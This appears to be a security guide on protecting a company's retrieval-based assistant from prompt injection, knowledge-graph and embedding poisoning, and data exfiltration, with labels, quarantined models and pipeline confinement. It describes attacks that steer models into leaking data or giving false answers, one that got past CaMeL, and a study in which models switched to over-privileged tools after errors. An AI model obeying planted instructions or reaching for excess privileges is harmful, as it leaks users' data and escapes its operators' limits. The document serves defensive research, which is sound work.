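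The end of a task is easy to identify for a single question but harder to identify for newer products. Techzine describes agents on Google's platform that run for days and remember earlier conversations. The designer of such an agent has to define when its task ends, for example when it delivers a report or after a fixed number of hours. Even then, withdrawing access can't take back data already written to a file, as the second ReLeak attack showed.

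### A budget question and a ticket summary

To see how far these choices narrow a search at Tarnbrook, suppose its 200,000 documents are 3,700 wiki pages, 150,000 emails (300 in each of 500 mailboxes), 40,000 tickets and 6,300 HR files. With their own permissions, an HR employee can search the wiki, her mailbox and the HR folder, which hold 10,300 documents, and a support agent can search the wiki, his mailbox and the tickets, which hold 44,000.

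| Request | Shared service account | User's own permissions | Only what the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR employee: how much of the training budget is left? | 200,000 | 10,300 | 3,700 |
| HR employee: does the pay budget allow a rise for one colleague? | 200,000 | 10,300 | 3,701 |
| Support agent: summarise one ticket | 200,000 | 44,000 | 1 |

The training budget is on a wiki page, so the HR employee's first question needs only the wiki. A search limited to the wiki would not retrieve an email about budgets that a stranger had sent her, as in GeminiJack. Any of her 500 colleagues could still plant an instruction in the wiki. That instruction could falsify the budget figure, but it could not retrieve a salary, because the HR folder is not on the list of sources for that request.

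Her second question also needs a salary. She could add the whole HR folder to the search, bringing the total to 10,000 documents. That is only 3 per cent fewer than the 10,300 she started with, but the 300 documents left out include every email from a stranger. The document count can therefore understate how much safer a search has become.

Even the HR folder can contain an attacker's text, because a colleague who wants a pay rise might have hidden an instruction in a note he submitted. If the user picks his name from the staff list and the application fetches only his salary record, which HR staff write themselves, the search covers 3,701 documents and excludes his notes.

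The ticket summary needs no search. The application fetches the ticket by its number, so an instruction planted by a customer is certain to reach the model, without having to rank highly in search results. It can expose little data, however, because the prompt contains the customer's own words and any internal notes that support staff have added, and the application can leave out the notes. The instruction can still distort the summary, so the support agent should have the original ticket beside it.

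If the agent also wants a solution, he can read the summary and type his own question into a new wiki search. Running both steps in one session would be quicker, but that session would combine the customer's text with access to 3,700 internal pages.

### Which tasks lose by narrowing

Many people use an assistant because they do not know where the answer is. Asking them to choose a source takes away part of what the company paid for, since someone who already knows that a rule is on the wiki could search the wiki herself. This is a serious objection, but how much it matters depends on the task.

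Some tasks need only one source, such as looking up a policy, summarising an open document, translating a letter or answering from a known budget page. Limiting the search to that source does not make the answers worse and may improve them, because emails that happen to mention the subject no longer take up places among the ten results.

Narrowing the search makes it harder to find a document when the user doesn't know where it is. The company can reduce this problem by offering an ordinary search that covers everything the user is allowed to read but lists only titles and links, and passes no text to a model. An instruction planted in a document has no effect on this search because no model reads it. The user then picks the documents she wants, and the assistant works from those.

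How much a search limit removes also depends on the job. If 100 of the HR employee's 300 emails come from outside, removing them from her default search leaves 10,200 of her 10,300 documents. The same rule would remove 40,100 of the support agent's 44,000 documents, because customers write the tickets. He needs a different limit, such as searching one customer's tickets at a time. An instruction planted by a customer would then appear in a prompt only with that customer's own tickets, not with other people's complaints and addresses. The agent could no longer ask whether anyone else has reported the same fault, though a staff-written wiki page of known faults could answer some of those questions.

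The reports on these four attacks do not measure how much worse answers become when searches are narrower. Tarnbrook could estimate this from its logs by checking which stores the useful answers cited for a few hundred past questions. If nine in ten drew on a single store, users would have to widen a narrow default search for about one question in ten.

In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Michael Bargury, technology chief of the AI security firm Zenity, compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to "a game of Whac-a-Mole". He recommends several layers of defence, with a focus on detecting misuse and reacting fast, instead of relying only on restricted access to individual files. His comparison fits a company that tries to hide sensitive files one by one from an agent that can open everything its user can. It fits less well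 when the retriever searches only sources on a short list, because nobody then has to find the sensitive files first. Detection is still worth having, but in SearchLeak the data had left before Copilot finished its answer, so even a fast reaction would have come too late to stop the first leak.

The hardest cases are tasks that need both an outsider's text and private data at the same time. For example, a manager preparing to negotiate with a supplier may want the assistant to compare the supplier's emails with Tarnbrook's price limits. She could have the assistant summarise the emails in one session and then make the comparison herself, but that leaves her with most of the work. If Tarnbrook lets the assistant read both in the same session, that session should have no way to send anything out.

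## Limit what the assistant may do after reading text that others could write

If the assistant had no way to send data, the manager could more safely use it to compare a supplier's emails with Tarnbrook's price limits, but she couldn't use it to email the comparison to a colleague who is allowed to see all of it. A more precise rule would allow or block each action based on where the text in the prompt came from and who is allowed to read it. Information-flow control does this with labels, which the application attaches to data and carries over to anything derived from it.

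### How labels combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks its source as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When a model reads several pieces together, nobody can reliably tell which of them shaped its output, so the output gets the strictest combination of their labels. For a prompt made of chunks c₁ to cₙ:

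integrity(prompt) = trusted if every chunk is trusted, otherwise untrusted

readers(prompt) = readers(c₁) ∩ readers(c₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(cₙ)

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, which keeps only the people on every list. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one chunk and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read an answer based on both.

The application checks two rules before it runs a tool. The integrity rule allows an action with consequences only if no untrusted text influenced the choice of action or its details. The confidentiality rule allows data to go only to people who may read it. With the confidentiality rule alone, a planted instruction can still trigger an email, but only to people already entitled to read its contents. With the integrity rule alone, a user can still share restricted data, and the application treats the sharing as intentional because the prompt contained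 no untrusted text.

### One request, with and without a stranger's email

One of Tarnbrook's six HR staff asks how much parental leave a salesperson has left. The retriever returns the wiki page on leave, the salesperson's record from the HR folder and possibly an email about leave from someone outside the company. Suppose Tarnbrook trusts only text that employees wrote while logged in.

| Text | Integrity | Permitted readers |
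|---|---|---|
| Wiki page | trusted | 500 staff |
| Leave record | trusted | 6 HR staff |
| Prompt with these two | trusted | 6 HR staff |
| Stranger's email | untrusted | the stranger and the HR employee |
| Prompt with all three | untrusted | the HR employee |

The stranger may read his own email, but the leave record takes him off the prompt's list. If the application applies both rules to anything that sends data, the labels have these effects:

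| Action | Prompt without the email | Prompt with the email |
|---|---|---|
| Show her the answer as plain text | allowed | allowed |
| Add a reminder to her private calendar | allowed | blocked |
| Email the answer to another member of HR | allowed | blocked |
| Email the answer to the salesperson | blocked | blocked |
| Load an image from an outside server | blocked | blocked |

An instruction in the email to send the record to the stranger fails even if the model obeys it. But the labels also stop the HR employee from telling the salesperson about his own leave, because the salesperson is not on the HR folder's list of readers. Tarnbrook could give each record its own list of readers. Or it could use the looser rule in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which lets data out if either the prompt is trusted or every recipient may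 read the data. The HR employee could then email the salesperson from the first prompt but not from the second.

### A model that reads but has no tools

One outside email is enough to make a whole prompt untrusted. To avoid this, the application can give the email to a second model. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recalls a design of this kind that he proposed in 2023:

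1. A privileged model, which can call tools, reads only the user's request and plans the steps.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes a summary.
3. The application stores the summary under a name such as $email-summary-1.
4. The privileged model asks the application to display $email-summary-1, without reading it.

A planted instruction can still change what the quarantined model writes. Willison reports an example from researchers at Google DeepMind, in which a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return his own address, so that the document goes to him even though the plan stays the same.

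The DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL to close this gap. Its privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Since Bob's address came from the notes, the interpreter treats it as untrusted. If the mail tool requires a trusted recipient, the user must approve the address before the application sends anything.

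The CaMeL researchers tested their design on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some with planted instructions. They claim that it "effectively solves" the benchmark, but say that prompt injection is not fully solved, because somebody has to write and maintain the rules. Kolluri and colleagues report that such designs, including CaMeL, reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent.

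Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, later got an attack past CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the assistant to let in her daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. An instruction in the message replaced the ID, and the assistant gave the attacker access to the front door. A rule requiring a trusted ID would have blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked the daughter's real ID until the owner approved it. A fixed plan therefore gives little protection unless the company also writes rules for the details of each action. The plans are also hard to check because, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains, the restricted language inherits features from Python that make it difficult to prove in advance where data can flow.

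### FIDES and its test results

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model see as much as it can without making the conversation untrusted.

1. When a tool returns a result, the application labels each field. It might label an email's date as trusted and its text as untrusted.
2. If a field's label is stricter than that of the conversation so far, the application stores the field as a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
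3. The model can pass the variable to a tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening it gives the rest of the conversation the stricter label.
4. The application checks the labels before each tool call and blocks calls that break a rule.

The application can also limit the quarantined model to yes-or-no answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker can then influence only one bit of information per answer. A company may decide to accept that risk, but the bits accumulate over many answers. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts FIDES in this way for assistants that operate a computer's screen, because the planning model would otherwise have no information about what is on the screen. The adapted version caps the number of steps, since repeated questions could eventually reveal everything hidden in the variables.

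Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which pairs 97 user tasks with 36 goals that an attacker might have. With GPT-4o and no label checks, a basic assistant carried out 152 planted instructions and FIDES carried out 21. With the checks on, neither carried out any.

That zero depends partly on the test's setup. The researchers labelled as untrusted every field where the benchmark plants instructions, so no attack could arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted. They also left out attacks that only altered a text or did something the rules allowed. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a company would have to label its own fields correctly without knowing where an attack will come from.

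The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The averages give the four groups of tasks equal weight.

| Assistant | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, without checks | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 | 84 |
| Basic, with checks | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 | 42 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 | 50 |

FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than a basic assistant with the same kind of checks, but 34 points fewer than an unprotected one. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing the names of variables. With OpenAI's o1 model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, compared with 41 per cent with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so a current one would probably lose less. But a better model can't recover all of the loss, because many banking tasks required the assistant to read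 a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are meant to prevent.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for developers who build their own assistants. By default, it treats data from an unlabelled source as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label leaves that source's data unprotected. Tarnbrook should instead treat an unlabelled chunk as untrusted and closed to all readers.

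### Rules about the path to a tool

Ji and colleagues label the parts of a system instead of individual pieces of data. Their framework, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, which means the system enforces its rules whatever the model outputs.

1. An administrator labels each tool, agent and index. The labels record, for example, whether an index contains unchecked text and how much harm a tool can do.
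2. During a request, SEAgent draws a graph of which parts have passed information to which others.
3. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path that led to it with the rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.
4. After the request, SEAgent clears the graph and the conversation. If a later request needs earlier text, SEAgent restores the text together with its path.

After the model has received text from an unchecked index, it may call only tools with the lowest level of sensitivity.

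In a version of the InjecAgent benchmark with poisoned search results, an unprotected agent carried out 50 to 80 per cent of the planted instructions, depending on the type of harm, while SEAgent carried out none. On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attackers' success rate from 39 per cent to zero.

Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on other benchmarks, so their results don't show how many AgentDojo tasks SEAgent would complete. They rewrote tasks from a benchmark called API-Bank as single requests:

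| Tools needed | Correct calls, unprotected | Correct calls, SEAgent | Harmless tasks blocked by SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 75% | 0% |
| Two | 79% | 71% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63% | 68% | 5% |

In the original multi-turn version, SEAgent averaged 68 per cent and the unprotected agent averaged 73 per cent. The researchers switched off SEAgent's rules for a test with several agents working together, so its good result there doesn't measure how much the rules reduce performance.

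SEAgent blocked only two harmless tasks. In both, the assistant had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to prevent this. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so trusting it would allow the kind of attack the rule was meant to prevent.

At Tarnbrook, one label for a whole index would be too coarse. A shared index that includes outside mail would count as unchecked, so even a search that returned only HR records would disable the mail tool. Tarnbrook would need separate indexes or a label on each chunk. It would also have to write its rules carefully, because SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches.

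### Simpler rules for a whole session

A reviewer can apply Willison's lethal trifecta without labels. If the permission map shows a session with private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, the company removes one of them. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is similar but also covers changes the agent can make (discussed in a November 2025 post listed in Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*). It allows an agent to do at most two of three things without human supervision: read untrusted text, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally.

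An assistant that reads HR files and emails from strangers, and can delete those files but has no way to send data out, passes the trifecta test but fails Meta's. Meta's rule also misses some attacks. A ticket assistant that can edit the wiki but sees no private data passes Meta's rule because it has only two of the three abilities, yet a customer's planted instruction could make it put a false bank account number on a wiki page.

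Both rules are easy to check and apply. Their main drawback is that they apply equally to every request in a session. An HR employee would lose her mail tool all day because she might open a stranger's message, whereas labels would let her use it until such a message entered the prompt. Some developers restrict assistants further. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) recommends a paper in which 11 researchers give up assistants that can carry out arbitrary tasks in return for better protection.

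### Close the ways out

FIDES normally checks labels only when the model calls a tool, and treats the answer on the user's screen as harmless. That would not have been enough against EchoLeak, which used an image in the answer. The application has to check everything its window does automatically, or switch it off. Tarnbrook could set these limits:

| Way out | How data could leave | Limit |
|---|---|---|
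| Automatic images | in the address that the browser requests | show only images from the application's own storage |
| Links | in the address, when the user clicks | let the model write only a source number, and have the application add that document's stored address |
| Generated files | in an outside address that a viewer or background service opens | remove outside addresses from the file and give it the prompt's labels |
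| Code | through any network connection | run the code without network access |
| Mail | in the text, to a recipient of the attacker's choice | save a draft for the user to check and send |

The limits on images and links must apply before the first words of an answer appear. A list of approved websites is not enough by itself, because EchoLeak and ReLeak both used approved Microsoft services that fetched other addresses on request, so Tarnbrook should approve only servers that cannot forward requests.

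The safest place to enforce these limits is where the data leaves. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that controls assistants in a web browser by checking the requests they send to websites. Rules about clicks and keystrokes would be hard to write, because the same click can do different things on different pages. Tarnbrook could likewise route all requests from its application's servers through one gateway. The employees' browsers would need their own restriction, such as a content security policy, which is sent with a web page and limits the servers the browser may load material from.

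Some outbound channels have to stay open because people need them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if a system allows outgoing mail, a planted instruction can still make the assistant hide sensitive data in a plausible email. Labels remain useful because they let the application make a separate decision about each message.

### Can the model choose low privileges itself?

Since the model picks the tools, a company might hope it can just tell the model to use the least powerful one. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this when nobody is attacking them. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six tools that could all complete it. Three of the tools had more privileges than the task needed, and the first call to each of the other three failed with a temporary error, such as a busy server.

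Six of the 11 models used an over-privileged tool before trying all three safer ones in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 65 per cent for the small model Qwen3-8B and below 10 per cent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made over-privileged choices much more common. GPT-5.2 chose an over-privileged tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one safer tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In one example, a small model was asked to enrol a student, received an error from the normal enrolment tool and switched to an administrator's tool that skipped every check.

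Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce the use of over-privileged tools. After one model was trained to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 42 to 7 per cent, but its use of over-privileged tools rose from 50 to 61 per cent. Yang and colleagues then added instructions to prefer low privileges and to retry before using anything more powerful. This reduced the use of over-privileged tools, but the effect weakened once the safer tools had failed.

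Training on this specific choice worked better. It lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 65 to 27 per cent, and a small reasoning model reached 19 per cent, with little loss of general ability. However, the training scenarios used the same kind of temporary errors as the test, so the models may have improved partly by learning that retrying usually works.

The best models did well enough for this to be a useful habit, and newer ones may do better. But the tasks were simulated and had no attacker, and a planted instruction could push the model towards the more powerful tool. The application should therefore offer only the tools a task needs. If a model has a tool for reading one ticket but none for searching the whole queue, it cannot resort to a full search when its first attempt fails.

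### When everyone can edit everything

If Tarnbrook trusts only a few careful authors on a wiki that all staff can edit, most prompts will contain something untrusted. Suppose one chunk in ten is untrusted, whatever the subject. The chance that all ten chunks in a prompt are trusted is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so about two prompts in three would be untrusted. If three chunks in ten were untrusted, the share would be 97 per cent. Microsoft acknowledges a related problem in its version of FIDES, where one untrusted item normally makes the rest of the run untrusted. The test results support the objection too, since simple checks halved the number of AgentDojo tasks that a basic assistant completed.

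How much this limit matters depends on what people use the assistant for. Untrusted text in the prompt blocks actions but not answers, so an employee who only wants to know the leave policy would notice no difference. For actions, the application can often keep untrusted text out of the prompt by storing it in a variable, as FIDES does. Only 5 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks required steps that depended on what the assistant found, compared with 43 per cent of its Slack tasks and 44 per cent of its banking tasks.

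Tarnbrook can also replace the two-way division between trusted and untrusted text with a finer integrity label, mentioned by Costa and colleagues, that lists everyone who may have written a text. When texts are combined, the new label lists the possible writers of all of them. Tarnbrook could then allow an action if everyone on the list has permission to do it. A prompt made from wiki pages could lead to a wiki edit, since all 500 possible writers may edit the wiki, but not to a change in somebody's salary. If the prompt also included an email from a stranger, Tarnbrook would allow neither action.

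Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that critics should compare labels with what many real assistants do, which is ask the user to approve every action with consequences. They therefore measure how many of those requests labels make unnecessary. In their tests on AgentDojo, basic label checks cut the number of approvals by up to a third without reducing the number of completed tasks. Their design, Prudentia, gives the planning model the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. It needed up to 47 per cent fewer approvals than FIDES.

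Prudentia can also prompt the user to vouch for a text instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten jobs for the assistant, the user approves the email once, and the assistant can then do all ten. This saves time, but one careless approval covers everything in the email. The approval window should therefore show the text that the parser extracted, including any that was invisible in the original.

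These tests included no attacks and counted interruptions on the assumption that a person would approve every request, so they do not show whether people would notice a malicious one. Willison worries that users who see too many requests will start approving them all. Fewer requests should help, but when the work consists of following outsiders' instructions, such as paying invoices that arrive by email, a person must still make most of the decisions even with labels.

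### False answers and other gaps

Costa and colleagues note that, even with labels, somebody who can see which tools an assistant calls, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the private data behind those choices. An attacker can also use the labels to disrupt the assistant. If a stranger sends HR dozens of emails about parental leave, every prompt on that subject may become untrusted, and the assistant will refuse to act on those prompts. Keeping outside mail out of default searches also prevents this.

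The larger gap is that the labels don't prevent false answers. The HR employee can still read a wrong number of weeks of leave that came from a stranger's email, and pass it on. A quarantined model doesn't solve this either. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes such a model return an empty summary. The application could refuse to display anything based on untrusted text, but then the assistant could no longer summarise a customer's complaint.

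Eve's false sales report would not count as untrusted if Tarnbrook trusted all its employees. The application can still tell the user who wrote each document in the prompt. It should take these names from the retriever's results, not from the model's citations, which Eve was able to manipulate. Bob would then have seen that Alice's report was also in the prompt and had a reason to open it before making a decision.

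## Confine the indexing pipeline

The limits described so far depend on the indexing pipeline keeping accurate records. The retriever filters by permission lists that the connector copied, and the labels on a prompt depend on what the pipeline recorded about each chunk. An intruder who controls the pipeline can change those records and get around the limits without planting any instructions. A designer should assume that any stage may one day be compromised, and give each stage so few permissions that an attacker could do little with them.

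### What an intruder gains at each stage

The parser is probably the easiest stage to break into, because it opens files from strangers. Formats such as PDF are complicated, and a bug in the parser could let a specially made file take control of it. At Tarnbrook, the parser shares the indexing service account with the embedding step. One malicious attachment could therefore let an attacker read or replace any chunk in the pipeline and send copies out over the network. The parser needs none of these permissions to turn a file into text.

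The table shows what happens when Tarnbrook gives every stage its own identity.

| Stage | Intruder's gain on the day of installation | New permissions | Intruder's gain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | all 200,000 documents; can send false text and false permission lists to the index | one connector per store, which reads only chosen parts of it and cannot write to it | documents from one store; can falsify text and lists for that store |
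| Parser | every chunk; can replace chunks and embeddings and send copies out | one file at a time, no network access | one file, with no way to send it out; can falsify that file's text |
| Embedding step | the same as the parser | receives batches of chunks, returns numbers, holds no standing credentials | the batches that pass through; can falsify their embeddings |
| Index writer | can falsify any entry, as can any other program that uses the indexing account | the only identity that may write to the index; cannot search it | can still falsify any entry, including its permission list |
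| Retriever | all 200,000 documents | read-only, and needs a credential from each user's login | whatever its current users may read |

Splitting the connector helps some stores more than others. An intruder in the wiki connector gets 3,700 pages that all staff can already read, whereas one in the mail connector still gets 150,000 emails. The index writer should identify each store by the connector's login, not by what the connector sends. Otherwise an intruder in the wiki connector could submit a chunk that claims to come from the HR folder. No connector should be able to change its source store, because Tarnbrook would need the originals to rebuild a damaged index.

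The parser should restart from a clean state for each file, so that an attacker who compromises it through one attachment no longer has access when it opens the next. It should also pass on the signs of hidden text that Thienpreecha and Subramanian used in their detector. If the parser marks a chunk as containing white or off-page text, later stages can label the chunk as untrusted or leave it out.

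If an outside supplier runs the embedding model, the pipeline needs a key to call it. A gateway can hold that key, add it to each request, and block connections to any other address. An intruder in the embedding step then cannot steal the key or send chunks elsewhere.

The index writer remains the most valuable target. An intruder who controlled it could mark a medical note as open to all 500 staff, and the retriever would then treat the note as open. The writer should therefore be a small program that opens no files and calls no models. Each night, a separate program with read-only access can compare the permission lists in the index with those in the source stores. These changes give Tarnbrook several more accounts to maintain, but most need little attention once set up.

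### Models that read documents during indexing

Some pipelines call a language model before anyone asks a question. *Chronological Knowledge Retrieval* (2026) describes a search system for construction projects in which a model finds the date of each meeting, lists the subjects of each document and merges similar subjects. Other systems have a model write summaries or build a knowledge graph.

At this point, the model can follow any instruction in a document, using whatever permissions the indexing program gives it. If the model can fetch linked web pages or look up an author in the staff directory, an instruction can cause it to use those tools. A document does not have to outrank others to reach the model, because the pipeline sends every document to it.

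*Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025) describes the same weakness in services that summarise uploaded files. A person who asks for a summary might notice if it is strange, but nobody reads the thousands that an indexing program writes overnight.

A summary can also hide where its content came from. *SAG* (2026) presents an indexing method in which the model must turn each chunk into exactly one event, however many topics the chunk covers. If a chunk of a ticket contained a customer's claim and a support agent's reply, the model could merge the two into one statement. When a model merges text from several documents, the result may have many authors, some unknown to the company. An index that records only "indexing service" as the author lacks the information that labels and permission checks need.

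### Poisoned graph indexes

Researchers have tested attacks on indexing models mainly by planting false facts in knowledge graphs. GraphRAG, a system from Microsoft, builds its graph in four steps:

1. It cuts the documents into chunks.
2. A model extracts the people, things and relationships in each chunk.
3. The system merges these into one graph and divides it into groups of closely linked entries, called communities.
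4. A model writes a summary of each community.

When someone asks a question, GraphRAG retrieves entries, relationships and summaries as well as chunks.

This process weakens some older attacks. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, began by trying the PoisonedRAG attack described earlier. The indexing model left out some of the false claims or favoured the more consistent facts around them. GraphRAG also prioritises relationships between entries with many links, and a newly invented entry has few.

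Liang and colleagues then designed GragPoison to attack graph indexes. Different questions can depend on the same relationship. For example, explaining how to detect the malware Stuxnet or how to block it requires knowing which technique it uses. GragPoison plants a false technique, presents it as a recent change so that it doesn't seem to contradict the old fact, and adds invented entries that link to it. Each false relationship affected an average of 2.3 to 3.4 questions. The attacker could only add text and had no access to the existing documents, the graph or GraphRAG's model.

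| Questions about | PoisonedRAG on an ordinary index | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GragPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88% | 58% | 89% |
| Geography | 72% | 59% | 76% |
| Medicine | 70% | 59% | 76% |
| Cyber security | 97% | 68% | 96% |

The percentages are the share of questions the system answered wrongly. They count any wrong answer, even one the attacker did not plan, so they may include some ordinary mistakes.

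Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, studied an attacker who can only edit existing text. Their targeted attack finds the passages that most influence the part of the graph a question uses, and has a model rewrite them. It produced the attacker's chosen false answer for 93 per cent of questions about *The Little Prince* and about 90 per cent of questions about each of two Wikipedia articles. The attack worked 56 per cent of the time when it rewrote one chunk and 91 per cent when it rewrote three. They stress that changing 48 of the novel's 94,496 words can be enough, but that was the smallest edit, and the average was 155 words.

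A second attack by the same group aims to damage the whole graph. It replaces pronouns with vaguer phrases or alters the form of a name, so that the indexing model no longer recognises that two mentions refer to the same person. Changing 60 words in a 134,072-word article lowered GraphRAG's accuracy from 95 to 50 per cent. LightRAG, a similar system, fell from 90 to 45 per cent. The best detector caught only 12 per cent of the chunks altered in the targeted attack, and most of its alarms were false.

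Each of these tests used one document and only 20 to 30 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In the targeted attack, the attacker also has to analyse a graph that he supposedly can't see. He would presumably build his own copy from the same text. A Tarnbrook employee could do that with the wiki, but a stranger could not do it with somebody's mailbox.

*KEPo* (2026) likewise finds that older attacks do poorly on graph indexes, and disguises its false facts as later developments of what the graph already contains. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) summarises this literature as showing that a graph adds a second attack surface rather than a second line of defence. It adds that each attack has its own test and definition of success, so the figures cannot be used to rank the attacks or the systems.

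The main lesson for a permission map is that someone with write access to one page or store can change answers about pages he has never edited. If Tarnbrook built one graph from all its stores, a stranger's email could add a false relationship to the node for an HR adviser named on the wiki, and the error could appear in answers to any employee.

### No tools, fixed fields and inherited labels

The GraphRAG experiments used planted false facts, not commands, so they do not measure how often an instruction would take over an indexing model. Tarnbrook can limit the damage without knowing that rate.

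The indexing model should have no tools. It receives text, returns text and keeps nothing between calls, so an instruction in one document cannot affect how the model reads the next. If the pipeline needs a linked page or an author's department, ordinary code can fetch it before the call.

The model should also return its output in a fixed format, and a program should check every field. For a ticket, the fields might be a date, a product from Tarnbrook's list and one of 20 types of fault. The program can discard anything else. A free-text field is riskier because an instruction copied into it can later reach the model that answers questions.

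A fixed format does not prevent false values. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) asked five models to turn industrial documents, such as safety sheets and supplier offers, into structured records. Of 3,000 attempts to interfere, 65 per cent succeeded. The most robust model, a version of Claude Sonnet, broke the required format in 1 per cent of attempts to make it do so, but accepted a false value in 45 per cent of attempts to insert one. GPT-4o accepted one every time. Attacks hidden in the source document, the kind an indexing model faces, succeeded 57 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those added to the prompt. The overall rate is a poor forecast for a current indexer, because three of the models were small and the five models generated the test documents from templates, with corrections by the researchers. Still, the gap between 1 and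 45 per cent suggests that a model can resist one kind of interference and remain vulnerable to another.

The model's output should inherit the labels of everything the model read. The program that calls the model, not the model itself, should attach those labels and the identifiers of the source chunks. For example, a summary about an HR adviser might draw on a wiki page with 500 permitted readers, a medical note with six, and an email in a salesperson's mailbox. If nobody is allowed to read all three, nobody is allowed to read the summary, so it is useless.

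Tarnbrook can avoid this by summarising documents together only if they have the same readers, and building a separate graph for each such group. A stranger's email could then distort only the graph for the mailbox it was sent to. However, no graph would link a fact in the HR folder to one on the wiki, although connecting scattered facts is the reason for having a graph. An HR employee's session could still retrieve from both graphs, but the answering model would have to connect the facts. The loss is probably small for Tarnbrook, which mostly answers questions about leave and tickets.

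### Correct text with a false embedding

An attacker who can change embeddings can control what the retriever returns without changing any document. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the embedding was (4, 3) for a question about parental leave and (−3, 4) for the canteen menu, so their similarity was 0. If an intruder replaces the menu's embedding with (4, 3), the similarity becomes 1 and the menu ranks first. A reviewer who reads the menu would find nothing wrong with it.

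Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, studied this problem in small devices that answer questions offline. Because such devices compute embeddings slowly, their publishers often send them digitally signed packages of text and ready-made embeddings. The signature proves who published the package and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the embeddings match the text. A dishonest employee with the signing key can therefore send harmless text with embeddings chosen to steer the search.

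The obvious check is to recompute each embedding and compare it with the one supplied. Two computers often produce slightly different numbers from the same text, so the check has to accept any embedding whose similarity to the recomputed one is at least some threshold τ. This allows the attacker to turn an embedding by an angle of up to arccos τ. Let θ₁ be the angle between the question and the best chunk, and θ₂ the angle between the question and its closest rival. The attacker can move the rival into first place if

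θ₂ − θ₁ < arccos τ

In the parental-leave example, θ₁ is about 16° for the parental-leave page and θ₂ is about 31° for the sick-leave page. A threshold of 0.99 allows a turn of 8°, which is too small to close the 14° gap. A threshold of 0.95 allows 18°, so the sick-leave page could take first place.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured these gaps for thousands of questions about Wikipedia passages, using two embedding models. The table gives the share of questions for which an attacker could change the top result, out of those for which the right passage originally came first.

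| Threshold τ | Angle allowed | BGE-M3 | MiniLM | BGE-M3, question wording unknown | MiniLM, question wording unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 25% | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 75% | 55% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 99.6% | 92% | 62% | 31% |
| 0.904 | 25.3° | 100% | 98% | 81% | 44% |

The last threshold comes from a real configuration, MiniLM running with 8-bit arithmetic. This saves time but alters the embeddings so much that a stricter check would reject more of the honestly computed ones. Each percentage treats questions separately, and a single altered index would not change all those results at once.

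To test the effect on answers, they also added one chunk stating that the requested information was not in the collection, with an embedding as close to each question as the check allowed. With the threshold at 0.904, the chunk was among the top three results for 94 of 100 questions, and the share of correct answers fell from 75 to 39 per cent. At 0.999, it reached the top three for only two questions, and accuracy hardly changed. A strict threshold therefore blocks an unrelated chunk fairly well, but still lets an attacker swap passages that were close in the ranking.

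Many indexes compress embeddings to save memory, which makes comparison much less useful because the check has to tolerate the error that compression introduces. Across five collections, 2 to 15 per cent of questions were exposed with moderate compression, to eight bits per number, and nearly all were exposed with the strongest forms. The researchers then attacked a compressed index of 57,638 financial documents. All 60 altered embeddings passed the check, and the attacker's document came first for a quarter of the 60 target questions.

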